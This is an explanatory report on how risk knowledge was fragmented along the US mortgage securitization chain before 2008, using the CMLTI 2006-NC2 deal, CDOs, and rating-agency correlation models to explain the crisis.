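# Fragmented risk knowledge along the mortgage securitization chain before 2008

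## How a home loan became part of a bond

A mortgage-backed security (MBS) is a bond that pays its holders from the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. The lender that makes the loans, called the originator, often finds borrowers through independent brokers and usually sells the loans soon after making them. The buyer, a bank or finance company called the securitizer, puts several thousand loans into a trust and sells bonds that are paid from the trust's income. The originator can use the money from selling its loans to make new ones, while the bondholders collect the interest and take on the risk that borrowers will stop paying.

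Most American bonds of this kind used to carry a guarantee from Ginnie Mae, a federal agency, or from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, shareholder-owned companies that Congress had chartered and that investors assumed the government would rescue. If a borrower defaulted, the guarantor covered the missing payments, so investors bore little credit risk. They still risked being repaid early, because borrowers refinance when interest rates fall, which is when the money is hardest to reinvest well. Jim Callahan, a former Salomon Brothers trader, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that investors knew they would get their money back but not when.

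Private bonds had no such guarantor, so their investors bore all of the credit risk. Banks built them from loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy: very large loans, subprime loans (to borrowers with a weak credit record or high debts) and "Alt-A" loans, which went to people with better credit on riskier terms. The private market drew level with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2004 and passed them in 2005, according to *The Mortgage Machine*, the chapter on lending in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. In 2006 it produced $1.15 trillion of securities, 71 percent of them subprime or Alt-A. Lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans that year, which the commission put at 23.5 percent of all mortgage lending. About 80 percent of the subprime loans made in 2005 and 2006 went into securities, according to *The Panic of 2007* by the Yale economist Gary Gorton (2008).

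### One pool of loans

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission followed a single private deal, CMLTI 2006-NC2, from the borrowers to the bondholders. The name refers to Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust and New Century, the California company that had made the loans. It was an ordinary deal, which the Commission's *Staff Data Projects* describe as one of hundreds issued in the years before the crisis.

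The pool held about 4,500 loans worth some $946 million, or roughly $210,000 each. New Century had made most of them in May, June and July 2006, just after national house prices peaked. The loans came from all fifty states, but more than a fifth were in California and more than a tenth in Florida. The typical loan was a hybrid adjustable-rate mortgage, which has a low rate for two or three years and then a much higher one. More than a third of the loans left the borrower with little or no equity in the house, often because a second mortgage had covered the down payment.

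Loans like these depended heavily on rising house prices. When the low rate ended, many borrowers could not afford the new payment and had to refinance or sell, which was easy only if the house had gained value. Gorton treats this as the defining feature of subprime lending. He points out that banks also securitized car loans and credit card debts, but no other kind of pool was so sensitive to the price of the assets behind it.

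New Century had no depositors, so it borrowed the money it lent. Eight banks and securities firms supplied most of it, largely through repo, which is short-term borrowing against collateral, with the mortgages themselves as the collateral. The lenders included Morgan Stanley, Barclays Capital, Bank of America and Bear Stearns. About two months later, in August 2006, Citigroup bought the pool, and New Century repaid its lenders and kept a premium. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company had at one point sold its loans three months ahead, before making them.

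Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust's *Underwriting Agreement* (2006) lists the firms that took over from there. One Citigroup company sold the loans to another, which placed them in the trust, and a third sold the bonds. Wells Fargo became the servicer, the company that collects borrowers' payments and handles defaults. Citibank administered the trust, and U.S. Bank acted as trustee for the bondholders. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and DBRS rated the bonds. The sale closed on September 28, 2006, so a loan made in June had changed hands several times before the borrower had made more than a few payments.

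### Who takes the losses first

The trust sold its bonds in slices called tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first and then to those below it, while losses reach the bottom tranche first. Bankers call this arrangement a waterfall. The table below groups the tranches by S&P rating and lists their sizes and some of their buyers, taken from the Commission's account. Interest is in percentage points above Libor, the rate at which banks lent to one another.

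| Tranches | Size ($ million) | S&P rating | Interest above Libor | Selected buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2-A, A2-B, A2-C | 737.0 | AAA | 0.04 to 0.24 | Fannie Mae (all of A1), Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago, banks and funds in the US, China, Germany, Italy and France |
| M-1 to M-3 | 97.5 | AA+ to AA- | 0.29 to 0.34 | Cheyne Finance, Parvest ABS Euribor, banks in Italy and China, asset managers, some CDOs |
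| M-4 to M-6 | 43.6 | A+ to A- | 0.39 to 0.46 | CDOs, one hedge fund |
| M-7 to M-9 | 30.2 | BBB+ to BBB- | 0.70 to 1.50 | CDOs, one bank, two asset managers |
| M-10, M-11 | 24.6 | BB+ and BB | 2.50 | CDOs and one asset manager (for M-10) |
| CE | 13.3 | none | whatever is left over | Citigroup, Capmark Financial Group |

The top four tranches made up 78 percent of the deal. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securitizations of other bonds, bought most of the bonds between the AAA tranches and the bottom slice, and nearly everything rated below AA.

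This example uses a $100 pool with roughly the same proportions. The columns give each slice's loss if the loans lose $3, $6, $10 or $25 in total.

| Slice | Size | Pool loses $3 | Pool loses $6 | Pool loses $10 | Pool loses $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $3 |
| AA | $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $10 |
| A | $5 | 0 | 0 | $3 | $5 |
| BBB | $3 | 0 | $2 | $3 | $3 |
| BB | $3 | $2 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
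| Unrated | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

A $100 pool loses $10 if one borrower in five defaults and each foreclosure recovers half of the debt. The AAA holders are still paid in full. They lose money only if pool losses pass $22, which would take defaults by more than two borrowers in five at the same recovery rate. The BBB slice starts to lose money once pool losses pass $4, and because it is only $3 thick, it is worthless once they reach $7.

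In actual deals, borrowers paid more interest than the bondholders received, and this surplus absorbed losses before any tranche did. In CMLTI 2006-NC2, the middle tranches would start losing money once losses passed a few percent of the pool, a threshold that would rise over time. Earlier private deals had protected investors by buying a guarantee from a bond insurer. By the mid-2000s, structures with many tranches had almost entirely replaced these deals, according to *The CDO Machine*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on securitizations of bonds. Investors now relied on the order of losses for protection that had once come from an insurer with its own money at stake and its own analysts.

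### Why the AAA rating decided who could buy

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how safe a debt is. S&P's grades reflect the likelihood of default, while Moody's reflect the expected loss, which also depends on how much investors would lose in a default. Grades from AAA to BBB- are investment grade, and lower grades are called speculative, or junk. The seller of the bonds pays for the rating.

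Moody's used a computer model to simulate losses on the CMLTI 2006-NC2 pool, and the estimate determined how thick the lower tranches had to be to protect the upper ones. The lead analyst noted that the pool resembled an earlier Citigroup pool of New Century loans, recommended the same amount of protection, and then adjusted the deal for riskier loans, such as those that required only interest payments at first. Moody's worked from the issuer's data and did not review individual loans. The agencies sometimes disagreed, as when Moody's gave the M-10 tranche its lowest investment-grade rating and S&P rated it one notch lower, as junk.

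That one rung could matter a great deal, because buyers and their regulators had written ratings into their rules. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74 percent of American fund managers could not buy securities below a minimum rating. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, US rules confined pension funds to securities rated A or higher and money market funds to the top short-term grades. Banks could buy lower-rated bonds, but they had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB bond, and ten times as much against a BB bond, as against one rated AAA or AA.

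Ratings also saved investors effort, because someone who could not model 4,500 mortgages could still compare the interest on two AAA bonds and buy the one that paid more. Fannie Mae's tranche paid 5.46 percent at issue, a little more than US government debt. Foreign banks, a hospital and the Kentucky state pension system bought AAA tranches of the same deal. The waterfall had turned more than three quarters of a pool of loans to risky borrowers into bonds that cautious institutions could hold.

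### Bonds made from other bonds

The AAA tranches sold easily, and hedge funds liked the bottom slice, which promised very high returns if all went well. The middle tranches were harder to sell. "So we created the investor," Credit Suisse banker Joe Donovan told an industry conference, referring to the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which bought them.

A CDO repeats the procedure one level up. A securities firm and a manager buy the middle tranches of many mortgage-backed securities, pool them, and issue new tranches with their own waterfall. The agencies rated about 80 percent of the new bonds AAA, although the pool consisted mainly of tranches with much lower grades. The argument was that if one BBB tranche failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time, so diversification would confine losses to the CDO's lower tranches. That holds only if the pooled tranches have little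 tendency to default together (low correlation). This was a large assumption for tranches $3 thick from pools of similar loans of similar age.

Kleros Real Estate Funding III was one of the CDOs that bought into the Citigroup deal. The Swiss bank UBS underwrote it, and Strategos Capital Management chose its assets, which included an A-rated tranche of CMLTI 2006-NC2 and junior tranches of many other mortgage deals. At least half of the bonds Kleros III issued below AAA went into other CDOs. A New Century borrower in Florida could therefore be three securitizations away from the investor who would lose money if the borrower stopped paying.

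Sales of CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities rose from $30 billion in 2003 to $225 billion in 2006, and between 2003 and 2007 Wall Street issued nearly $700 billion of CDOs that contained mortgage-backed securities. CDOs affected lending more than these sums suggest. BBB tranches made up only about 3 percent of a pool like Citigroup's, so each dollar a CDO spent on them helped sell about thirty dollars of mortgages. Traders called this demand "the CDO bid". It pushed up prices for these tranches and drove out the investors who had bought them before.

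The last instrument is the credit default swap, a contract in which one party pays a regular fee and the other covers the loss if a named bond defaults. A bank might pay $10,000 a year to protect a $10 million CDO tranche. The swap works much like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the bond, so people could also use swaps to bet on mortgage bonds or against them. AIG, an American insurance group, sold large amounts of protection on CDO tranches. Much of it covered super-senior tranches, the top slices, which were last to bear losses and which their holders treated as nearly riskless. AIG's promise made these tranches look even safer, but the risk had moved to AIG, which would have to pay if the CDOs failed.

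### The collapse, 2007 to 2008

The chain came apart over about eighteen months.

- April 2007: New Century, then the second-largest subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy, as reported in National Mortgage News' *Probe Faults New Century Management*. Prices on the ABX index, which had tracked the cost of insuring subprime bonds since January 2006, fell steeply during the year.
- July 2007: Moody's downgraded hundreds of subprime bonds at once, among them three tranches of CMLTI 2006-NC2 that were less than a year old. House prices had so far fallen by only a few percent.
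- August 2007: BNP Paribas, a French bank, stopped withdrawals from three funds. One was Parvest ABS Euribor, which had bought part of the Citigroup deal's M-2 tranche. Investors stopped renewing their short-term loans to vehicles that held mortgage bonds, such as Cheyne Finance, a buyer of M-1. Gorton compares this to the bank runs of 1907, with money market lenders in the place of depositors.
- October 2007: Moody's downgraded more of the deal's middle tranches. By the end of 2008 it had cut the rating of every tranche, including the AAA ones.
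- March 2008: Bear Stearns ran out of cash, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve.
- September 2008: The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, and the next day the Federal Reserve rescued AIG.
- October 2008: The International Monetary Fund estimated the losses across the financial system at $1.4 trillion. As MacKenzie notes, the largest single category, $290 billion, was CDOs made from mortgage and similar bonds.

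Subprime bonds were a small part of world finance. In the London Review of Books, MacKenzie cited a Bank of England figure of $0.7 trillion for the autumn of 2007, about 2.5 percent of all corporate loans and non-government bonds. The quality of new subprime loans had been visibly deteriorating for some time before 2007, according to *The risk of relying on reputational capital* (Frankel 2009), a Bank for International Settlements study of New Century's failure. New Century's lenders, Citigroup, the rating agencies, the CDO managers and AIG all employed people to judge credit, and each firm examined these loans or something made from them. Yet the prospect that the loans would fail together, and take the AAA bonds down with them, surprised most people in the system.

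There are three main explanations. The first, which Gorton sets out in detail, is that no party had complete information, because details about the loans were lost as the risk moved along the chain. The second is that people inside the lenders and banks knew how bad the loans were and hid it from the buyers. The third is that nearly everyone, including insiders, wrongly believed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once.

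## The view that each party saw only one piece of the risk

The first explanation is that the firms along the chain divided the work, and each passed the next only a summary of what it had learned. This explanation does not assume that anyone acted in bad faith. A lender could judge a borrower and a rating agency could model a pool of mortgages, but seeing that pools all over the country might fail together required combining what the firms knew, and no one was responsible for doing that.

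### What each firm held and handed on

| Link | What it held | What it passed on | What dropped out | Why it stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker and originator | Knowledge of the borrower and the house | A loan file and a line of data | Anything the form had no field for, such as doubts about an income | It earned its money on volume and soon sold the loan |
| Securitizer and its loan checkers | Data on every loan, and checks on some of them | Averages for the pool | Findings on particular loans | Buyers asked for a rating and a yield |
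| Rating agency | The issuer's data and a loss model | One grade per tranche | How far the grade depended on house prices | Checking the loans was someone else's task |
| CDO manager | A list of tranches | Portfolio limits and a new set of ratings | The loans beneath each tranche | Fees rose with the size of the portfolio |
| Bond insurer or swap seller | A model of the CDO's losses | A promise to pay | The identity of whoever would bear the loss | The tranches looked nearly riskless |
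| Final investor | A rating, a yield and a manager's name | Money for more loans | An outside check on everyone else | Analysis cost more than the extra yield was worth |

Brokers and loan officers knew most about the borrowers, but they never recorded much of what they knew. Gorton describes a typical deal from July 2005, Structured Asset Investment Loan Trust 2005-6. In each of its four pools, between 33 and 40 percent of the loans were "stated" loans, for which the lender wrote down the income the borrower gave and did not ask for full proof. A later buyer could look up that percentage but could not tell from it what the borrowers earned or whether the broker had believed them.

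Securitizers paid outside firms to check some of the loans in a pool against the lender's standards. The largest such firm was Clayton Holdings, whose former president testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Clayton reported its findings to the bank that hired it, while investors received a prospectus that gave averages for the whole pool.

The rating agencies reduced the information about the pool further, to a grade. In *Statement of Richard Michalek*, the former Moody's officer told the Commission that structured products almost by definition give rise to new and more complicated ones. The agencies kept the same letter grades as they went from rating a single company or homeowner to rating a slice of a pool, and then a slice of a pool of slices.

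The bankers who arranged CDOs took the rating agencies' grades as given. Michael Lamont, a former co-head of CDOs at Deutsche Bank, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that judging the agencies' assumptions "was not what we brought to the table". Chris Ricciardi, who had run the CDO desk at Merrill Lynch, said he did not track how the CDOs performed after he underwrote them.

The CDO managers who chose the mortgage bonds did not necessarily know them well. Mark Adelson, then an analyst at Nomura Securities, said these managers were mostly "derivatives folks" without a background in mortgages or property, and contrasted them with the bond insurers who had once analyzed mortgage deals but had since backed away. Wing Chau, who ran two CDO management firms, described the job as building structures that the rating agencies would approve and investors would buy, and said that the stability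 of the ratings had lulled him. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, securities firms sometimes limited a manager's choice by providing a ready-made portfolio to pick from.

Earlier CDOs had mixed mobile home loans, aircraft leases and mutual fund fees, and several of these assets did badly. Many in the industry concluded that no manager could be an expert in so many fields, so managers moved into home loans, looking for something they understood. In doing so, they gave up much of the diversity that was supposed to make a CDO safe.

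AIG's promise to cover losses reassured the banks that bought it. Craig Broderick, the chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Commission that AIG appeared to have "unquestioned expertise". AIG relied on a model designed by Gorton, the main theorist of the lost information, so he too had to work without that information.

Buyers at the end of the chain wanted something close to a government bond that paid slightly more. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how foreign investors found it in AAA mortgage bonds. Bhide (2023), in *Accident Waiting to Happen*, argues that academic theories and regulations with roots in the 1930s encouraged financiers to rely on "blind diversification" instead of checking borrowers and keeping up relationships with them. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of deals gains little by studying any one of them. Bhide considers this a defect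 of modern finance in general, whereas Gorton thinks the trouble came from the peculiar design of subprime securities. Some evidence supports Gorton, since pools of car loans and credit card debts also had distant, diversified owners and did not collapse in the same way.

### Gorton: nobody could locate the losses

Gorton argues that a fall in house prices could turn into a panic across the financial system because lenders and investors could not tell where the losses were or how large they would become. He uses a deliberately simple example to show how hard the securities were to value.

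Put a single $100 mortgage into an MBS with a $20 bottom tranche and an $80 top tranche. A CDO buys the top tranche and divides it again, into $15 at the bottom and $65 at the top. If the borrower defaults and the lender loses L dollars, the losses are:

- top MBS tranche: M = max(L − 20, 0)
- top CDO tranche: max(M − 15, 0)

If the loss on the house is $30, the MBS tranche loses $10 and the top CDO tranche loses nothing. If the loss is $40, the MBS tranche loses $20 and the top CDO tranche loses $5. The top CDO tranche is safe until the loss on the house passes $35. An investor needs to know the size of both cushions to work out that threshold, and what the house would sell for to judge the danger.

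A CDO holding a hundred tranches from a hundred deals would be backed by about 450,000 mortgages if each pool were the size of Citigroup's. Each deal also had triggers, rules that redirected payments when losses or late payments passed a set level. The CDO had its own triggers, which varied between CDOs, so an analyst had to model each CDO separately. Commercial software could handle the payment rules, but the user had to supply the assumptions about losses. Some of the assets were themselves CDO tranches, about 19 percent of a typical CDO built from higher-grade bonds by Citigroup's estimate, and these needed the same analysis.

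Rough loss estimates were little help because the tranches were so thin. Someone who misjudged the losses on the earlier $100 pool by three dollars could be wrong about the entire value of its BBB slice.

A CDO investor received regular reports that listed the bonds in the portfolio but not the loans inside those bonds. The list also changed, because managers could typically trade a limited share of the portfolio, perhaps 10 percent a year for the first three years. Investors often committed their money before the manager had finished buying. Gorton concludes that the buyer of a CDO tranche could not carry out a drilldown, an analysis that goes through every layer to the loans. This is what he means when he writes that information was "lost". The originators still had their files but could not use what they knew to value the securities further up.

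Even a full register of bondholders would not have shown who would bear the losses. For example, a bank could borrow at 0.05 percentage points above Libor, buy an AAA CDO tranche that paid 0.30 points above Libor, and pay 0.15 points for a credit default swap on it. The bank would keep a margin of 0.10 points and appear to carry no credit risk. The bank would hold the tranche, but under a private contract the seller of the swap would cover any loss. Gorton could find no figures on how common these trades were.

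Swaps also allowed CDOs to take on the risk of bonds they did not own. According to Federal Reserve calculations that Gorton reproduces, $15.7 billion of BBB-rated subprime bonds were issued in 2006, and CDOs had $30.3 billion of exposure to them. For each extra dollar of exposure, someone else stood to gain if the bonds failed, so the system as a whole carried no additional risk. But outsiders did not know who had taken which side.

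Gorton's best evidence is the run of 2007 on structured investment vehicles (SIVs), companies that borrowed for short periods to buy highly rated bonds. Standard & Poor's reviewed their holdings that August and found that, on average, subprime and home equity securities made up about 2 percent of their assets, and CDOs of such securities less than 0.3 percent. Lenders withdrew anyway. The SIVs' debts fell from $400 billion in August to $300 billion in December, and by then the sponsoring banks held much of the remaining short-term paper. Two vehicles had far more subprime exposure than the rest, and a lender who could not be sure which ones were dangerous had good reason to leave them all. More than 40 percent of the SIVs' assets were claims on financial firms, so lenders may instead have feared for the banks, as Gorton acknowledges, though that fear was partly about which banks held the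 losses.

The dealers who built the securities understood them far better than the buyers did, but even the dealers did not know where the risk had ended up. Buyers relied on ratings and on their relationships with the sellers, which worked as long as they trusted both. They had little else to go by until the ABX index gave subprime bonds a public price.

### Judge: each deal adds a fragmentation node

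Gorton presents the chain as peculiar to subprime loans. In *Fragmentation Nodes* (2012), Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, looks for a mechanism that could also appear in other markets. She had worked with securitization clients as a practicing lawyer and, according to Columbia Law School's *Deconstructing the Financial Crisis* (2013), was surprised when she entered academia by how much the literature's assumptions differed from actual deals.

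A fragmentation node is the set of contracts and other arrangements that a bank puts in place each time it completes an MBS or a CDO. Judge identifies four sources of complexity in it:

- It splits the claim on each home loan among many holders. Citigroup's deal had sixteen tranches, most of them with several owners.
- What each holder is owed depends on later events, such as losses passing a trigger, and so changes over time.
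- The holders' interests can conflict. When a borrower falls behind, the top tranche may do best from a quick foreclosure, while the bottom tranche gains from any delay.
- It puts one more step between the investor and the house.

Bankers developed these structures through a series of changes that each looked like a modest variation on the last. Judge thinks this helps explain why neither regulators nor investors examined the result more closely.

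One consequence is the loss of information, which Judge describes much as Gorton does, though she adds that it probably helped inflate the housing bubble as well as spread the panic. The other is what she calls stickiness, meaning that the terms of a loan become hard to change. A bank that keeps a loan can lower a struggling borrower's payments if this costs less than foreclosing. In a securitization, a servicer has to make that choice for scattered owners who may want different things. More borrowers then lose their homes, and the extra foreclosures push down house prices, which causes more defaults. In Judge's account, the chain made the losses larger as well as harder to see. She doubts that disclosure alone could solve this and also proposes shortening the chains.

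Later research supports part of the argument. *Multiple Tranches Information Asymmetry and the Impediments to Mortgage Renegotiation* (2019) compares loans within the same deal, which removes many of the differences between deals, and finds that servicers were more likely to renegotiate delinquent loans when the pool backed fewer tranches. *Foreclosing Modifications*, a law review article, instead finds that investor contracts did not prevent most modifications, and that servicers' own costs and revenues made foreclosure the better choice for them. Both findings can be true, because a servicer that prefers to foreclose is freer to do so when the owners are spread over many tranches and disagree with one another.

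### Knowledge hidden inside organizations

Information also went missing within firms. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this problem structural secrecy in her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In an organization that divides its work, people see their own part and describe it in their own technical language. Each level of management reads a shorter version than the level below, and doubts get left out, though no one sets out to hide them. Engineers had known for years that seals on the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding, but reviews had repeatedly treated the problem as an acceptable risk.

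Vaughan studied NASA, but Kaniadakis (2016) comes close to her idea in writing about mortgages in *Standardization of Information and Financial Innovation*. Kaniadakis argues that lenders and investors needed common standards to understand the same credit risk. The industry instead pursued efficiency through specialization, which split the supply chain into separate functions and fragmented the analysis of risk. MacKenzie finds a similar split between how market participants evaluated mortgage bonds and how they evaluated CDOs, even though the two were built in much the same way.

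Gillian Tett, a Financial Times journalist trained in anthropology who had worried about credit default swaps before the crisis, leaves more room for motive in her account of the banks. In an interview in CounterPunch's *How Will Gillian Tett Connect With the Natives of the US Left?* (2011), she called the banks "incredibly tribal". She said departments competed and held on to what they knew, so only the people at the top could see the whole. This is closer to the deliberate secrecy that Costas and Grey, in *Secrecy at Work*, find in every organization. Some of that secrecy keeps knowledge from competitors.

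Citigroup fits Tett's description up to a point. Its CDO desk financed some CDOs with short-term debt and promised that the bank would buy this debt if no one else would. Several departments examined these promises, but each looked at a different part of the risk. The committee that approved new products considered the credit quality of the bonds behind the promises, but not the chance that the whole market would close. The treasury department set one limit on the promises, and risk management set another on a wider group of assets. A financial control group later objected that the desk had priced the promises without allowing for a sudden demand for cash.

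Tett's claim about the top of the bank has weaker support. In February 2008 John Lyons, a senior federal bank examiner, sent Citigroup a letter that the Columbia Journalism Review (2011) summarized as saying the bank did not know what it owned or how to value it. Lyons also wrote that the board had no effective oversight role. If he was right, Citigroup's leaders could not see the whole risk either, which fits Vaughan's account better than Tett's.

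### Could not see, or did not look

If this view is right, each firm's work should look mostly honest and competent given the information it had, and the serious mistake should appear only in the combined result. The sellers' losses are some evidence for this. UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup wrote down billions on the kind of securities they sold, and around eighty subprime lenders left the business after the end of 2006, many through bankruptcy. Gorton uses these facts to dispute the common claim that originators stopped caring about loan quality because they sold their loans. He argues that they kept some of the risk, at least while loans and bonds waited to be sold. But a firm can hold a risk for months without examining it, and the losses came after years of fees and bonuses.

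The view also implies that loans should do worse when they pass between unconnected firms. James (2009), in *Works of Friction?*, tested something close to this on pools of Alt-A loans from 2003 to 2007. He ranked deals by their "distance from loss", which was greater when the originator had no corporate tie to the securitizer or servicer. After controlling for differences in borrowers and deals, he found significantly higher losses and foreclosure rates at greater distance. James attributes the result to incentives, since an originator has less reason to be careful when it sells to an unconnected firm. The result would look the same if originators had been careful but the unconnected firms had failed to learn what the originators knew about the loans.

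Most of the evidence leaves unclear whether each party could not see the rest of the risk or did not look. Lamont's remark about what his bank brought to the table could describe a sensible division of labor or excuse a failure to ask. Gorton's paper is consistent with both readings. He says that a CDO buyer could not have examined all the underlying loans, but that an investor in an ordinary MBS could have done so with some difficulty. In December 2007 UBS published a count of the deals inside 420 CDOs, which came to 4,008 mortgage securitizations, 1,746 of them subprime. Counting the deals is much easier than valuing them, but the count shows that a large bank could identify what CDOs held when it had a reason to. Gorton also writes that market participants widely understood that the securities depended on house prices and that there was probably a housing bubble, but did not know when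 it would end or who would bear the losses.

HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* quotes Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, rejecting the idea that no one could have seen the crisis coming. Knowledge could travel along the chain because people moved between its parts. Clayton's former president had worked in lending, securitization and servicing, and had run the subprime lender Long Beach Mortgage for about nine months before he moved to Clayton, which checked other lenders' loans.

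The view explains some links in the chain better than others. A money market fund that lent to an SIV could not have traced its exposure to the subprime loans of 2006 at any reasonable cost. Securitizers, however, had paid for checks on their own loans and, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, ignored the results.

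## How the same mortgage risk was rated twice by separate teams

The rating agencies are the best-documented case of divided knowledge. Within each of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, one team rated mortgage-backed securities and another rated CDOs. When a CDO held mortgage bonds, the CDO team started from the ratings its colleagues had given those bonds and did not re-examine the underlying loans. MacKenzie used manuals, trade magazines and 87 interviews with people in the market to trace how this arrangement came about. Sixteen of the interviewees had worked for rating agencies, mostly on CDOs, so his account of the mortgage teams relies more on documents.

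### Two teams with different methods

S&P's mortgage analysts rated a tranche AAA only if it would still pay in full when borrowers defaulted as often as they had in the Great Depression. They compared each new pool with a benchmark pool of ordinary loans and required more protection for every feature that made it riskier. In MacKenzie's illustration, a depression that made 10 percent of the benchmark loans default might make 40 percent of subprime loans with little documentation default, and the AAA tranche had to withstand that default rate. The analysts did not quantify borrowers' tendency to default together, because the scenario already assumed that they would. They also penalized pools concentrated in one region, so lenders spread their pools across the country.

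CDOs began with company debt, and the agencies at first rated them in much the same way. In the late 1990s specialists in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, took over the banks' CDO business. They wanted a mathematical model that stated correlation as an explicit number, and they found it in the Gaussian copula family of models. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, had developed the first of these for bank loans. According to MacKenzie and Spears (2014) in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, David Li later added the idea of a copula, a function that links separate probabilities, which he borrowed from actuarial science. S&P adopted a Gaussian copula for rating CDOs in November 2001, Fitch in 2003 and Moody's in 2004.

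Mortgage CDOs were becoming a sizeable business at about the same time, and the CDO teams at all three agencies took on the work. These teams already rated CDOs of corporate debt by reusing the ratings that colleagues had given the companies' bonds. If they treated a mortgage bond like a corporate bond, they could keep their software almost unchanged. One interviewee said that communication between the two groups at his agency was very poor. MacKenzie doubts that better relations would have helped as long as each group kept to its usual methods.

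### What correlation does to a pool of bonds

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the stakes with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The senior claim loses money only if both bonds default, so it is safer than either bond only if one can survive when the other defaults. If the bonds are independent, the chance that both default is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If they always default together, the chance is 10 percent, and the senior claim is no safer than either bond.

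For a larger pool, the simplest Gaussian copula gives each bond *i* a score:

- Xᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all the bonds share, and Zᵢ is luck that affects only bond *i*. They are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of any two bonds have correlation ρ. A bond defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeler sets to match the bond's probability of default, *p*. For a 5 percent probability, the threshold is −1.645.

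In a very large pool the individual luck averages out, so the economy alone determines what share of the bonds defaults. The chance that this share exceeds *x* is:

- P(share > x) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x)] / √ρ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When *x* is one half, Φ⁻¹(*x*) is zero and the formula becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ). At a correlation of 0.3 this is Φ(−1.645 / 0.548) = Φ(−3.00), or 0.13 percent. At 0.8 it is Φ(−1.645 / 0.894) = Φ(−1.84), or 3.3 percent. On average 5 percent of the bonds default in both cases, but more than half of them are about 25 times as likely to default together at the higher correlation.

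The same formula gives the largest AAA tranche a bank can make. About one AAA corporate bond in a thousand defaults over five years, according to *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin 2020), a review of research on fraud in the crisis. The table applies that standard to the pool above and assumes that a defaulted bond pays nothing.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that more than half the bonds default | Lower tranches needed to protect the AAA tranche | Largest possible AAA tranche |
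|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 52% of the pool | 48% of the pool |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 78% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 99% | under 1% |

The agencies assumed that BBB bonds would default less often than this and that investors would recover part of their money, so actual AAA tranches were larger. They would still have shrunk quickly as the correlation rose. One of MacKenzie's interviewees told him that a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage tranches unviable, and the table shows why. Banks profited by buying bonds that paid BBB interest and financing most of the purchase with AAA tranches that paid much less. With a small AAA tranche, a bank had to raise most of the money from investors who wanted higher interest, which left little or no profit.

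### Where the figure of 0.3 came from

Banks could estimate correlations for company debt from stock prices, but mortgage bonds had no stock prices and few past defaults to study. Until February 2007, traders also had no index of mortgage tranches from which to infer the market's view of correlations.

S&P had set the correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3. An interviewee said S&P chose the number "partly to maintain consistency with the previous notching scheme". Under that scheme, analysts cut the grades of all the debts from any industry that made up more than 8 percent of a pool, and 0.3 tended to produce similar ratings. S&P then used 0.3 again for two mortgage bonds of the same type. MacKenzie cites a published account implying that S&P also managed to estimate the figure from data, and an interviewee who said the data were too thin.

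Moody's based its correlation estimates on its own record of past upgrades and downgrades, plus some judgment. It started at 0.22 for two subprime bonds and added 0.1 if they were issued in the same year, so a common pairing had a correlation of 0.32.

Fitch's figure for subprime bonds was apparently 0.55, which does not necessarily contradict the claim that 0.5 would have ended the business. Fitch's software simulated one year at a time and treated the years as independent, so a bad year did not make the next one more likely to be bad. It therefore needed a higher setting to produce the same clustering of defaults. Fitch also mattered less over time, as its share of CDO ratings fell from about 65 percent before 2004 to about 15 percent in 2006 and 2007.

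### Diversification counted twice

A pool of several thousand mortgages from fifty states is well diversified, so one borrower's divorce or one town's factory closure hardly affects it. The mortgage team gave the bonds credit for this. The CDO team then pooled a hundred of these bonds and gave credit for diversification again, which MacKenzie compares to eating the same free lunch twice. There was little left to diversify, because the remaining risk was mostly systematic, such as a fall in house prices across the country.

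The second step makes sense for company bonds because a single company carries a lot of risk of its own, such as losing a lawsuit or choosing a bad chief executive. Pooling a hundred companies spreads those risks.

Extending the two-bond example shows the double count. The junior claim loses money if either bond defaults, which happens 19 percent of the time if the bonds are independent. Coval and colleagues combine two such junior claims from separate pools and divide them again. The new senior claim loses money only if both junior claims do. If the pools are independent, that risk is 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6 percent, well below that of the original bonds. But if one event hits both pools and the junior claims always lose money together, the risk is still 19 percent.

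In the $100 mortgage pool described earlier, the BBB slice is worthless once the pool loses $7, while the AAA slice is safe until losses pass $22. If a CDO holds the BBB slices of a hundred such pools and each pool loses $7, even the CDO's AAA investors lose everything, while AAA investors in the original pools lose nothing.

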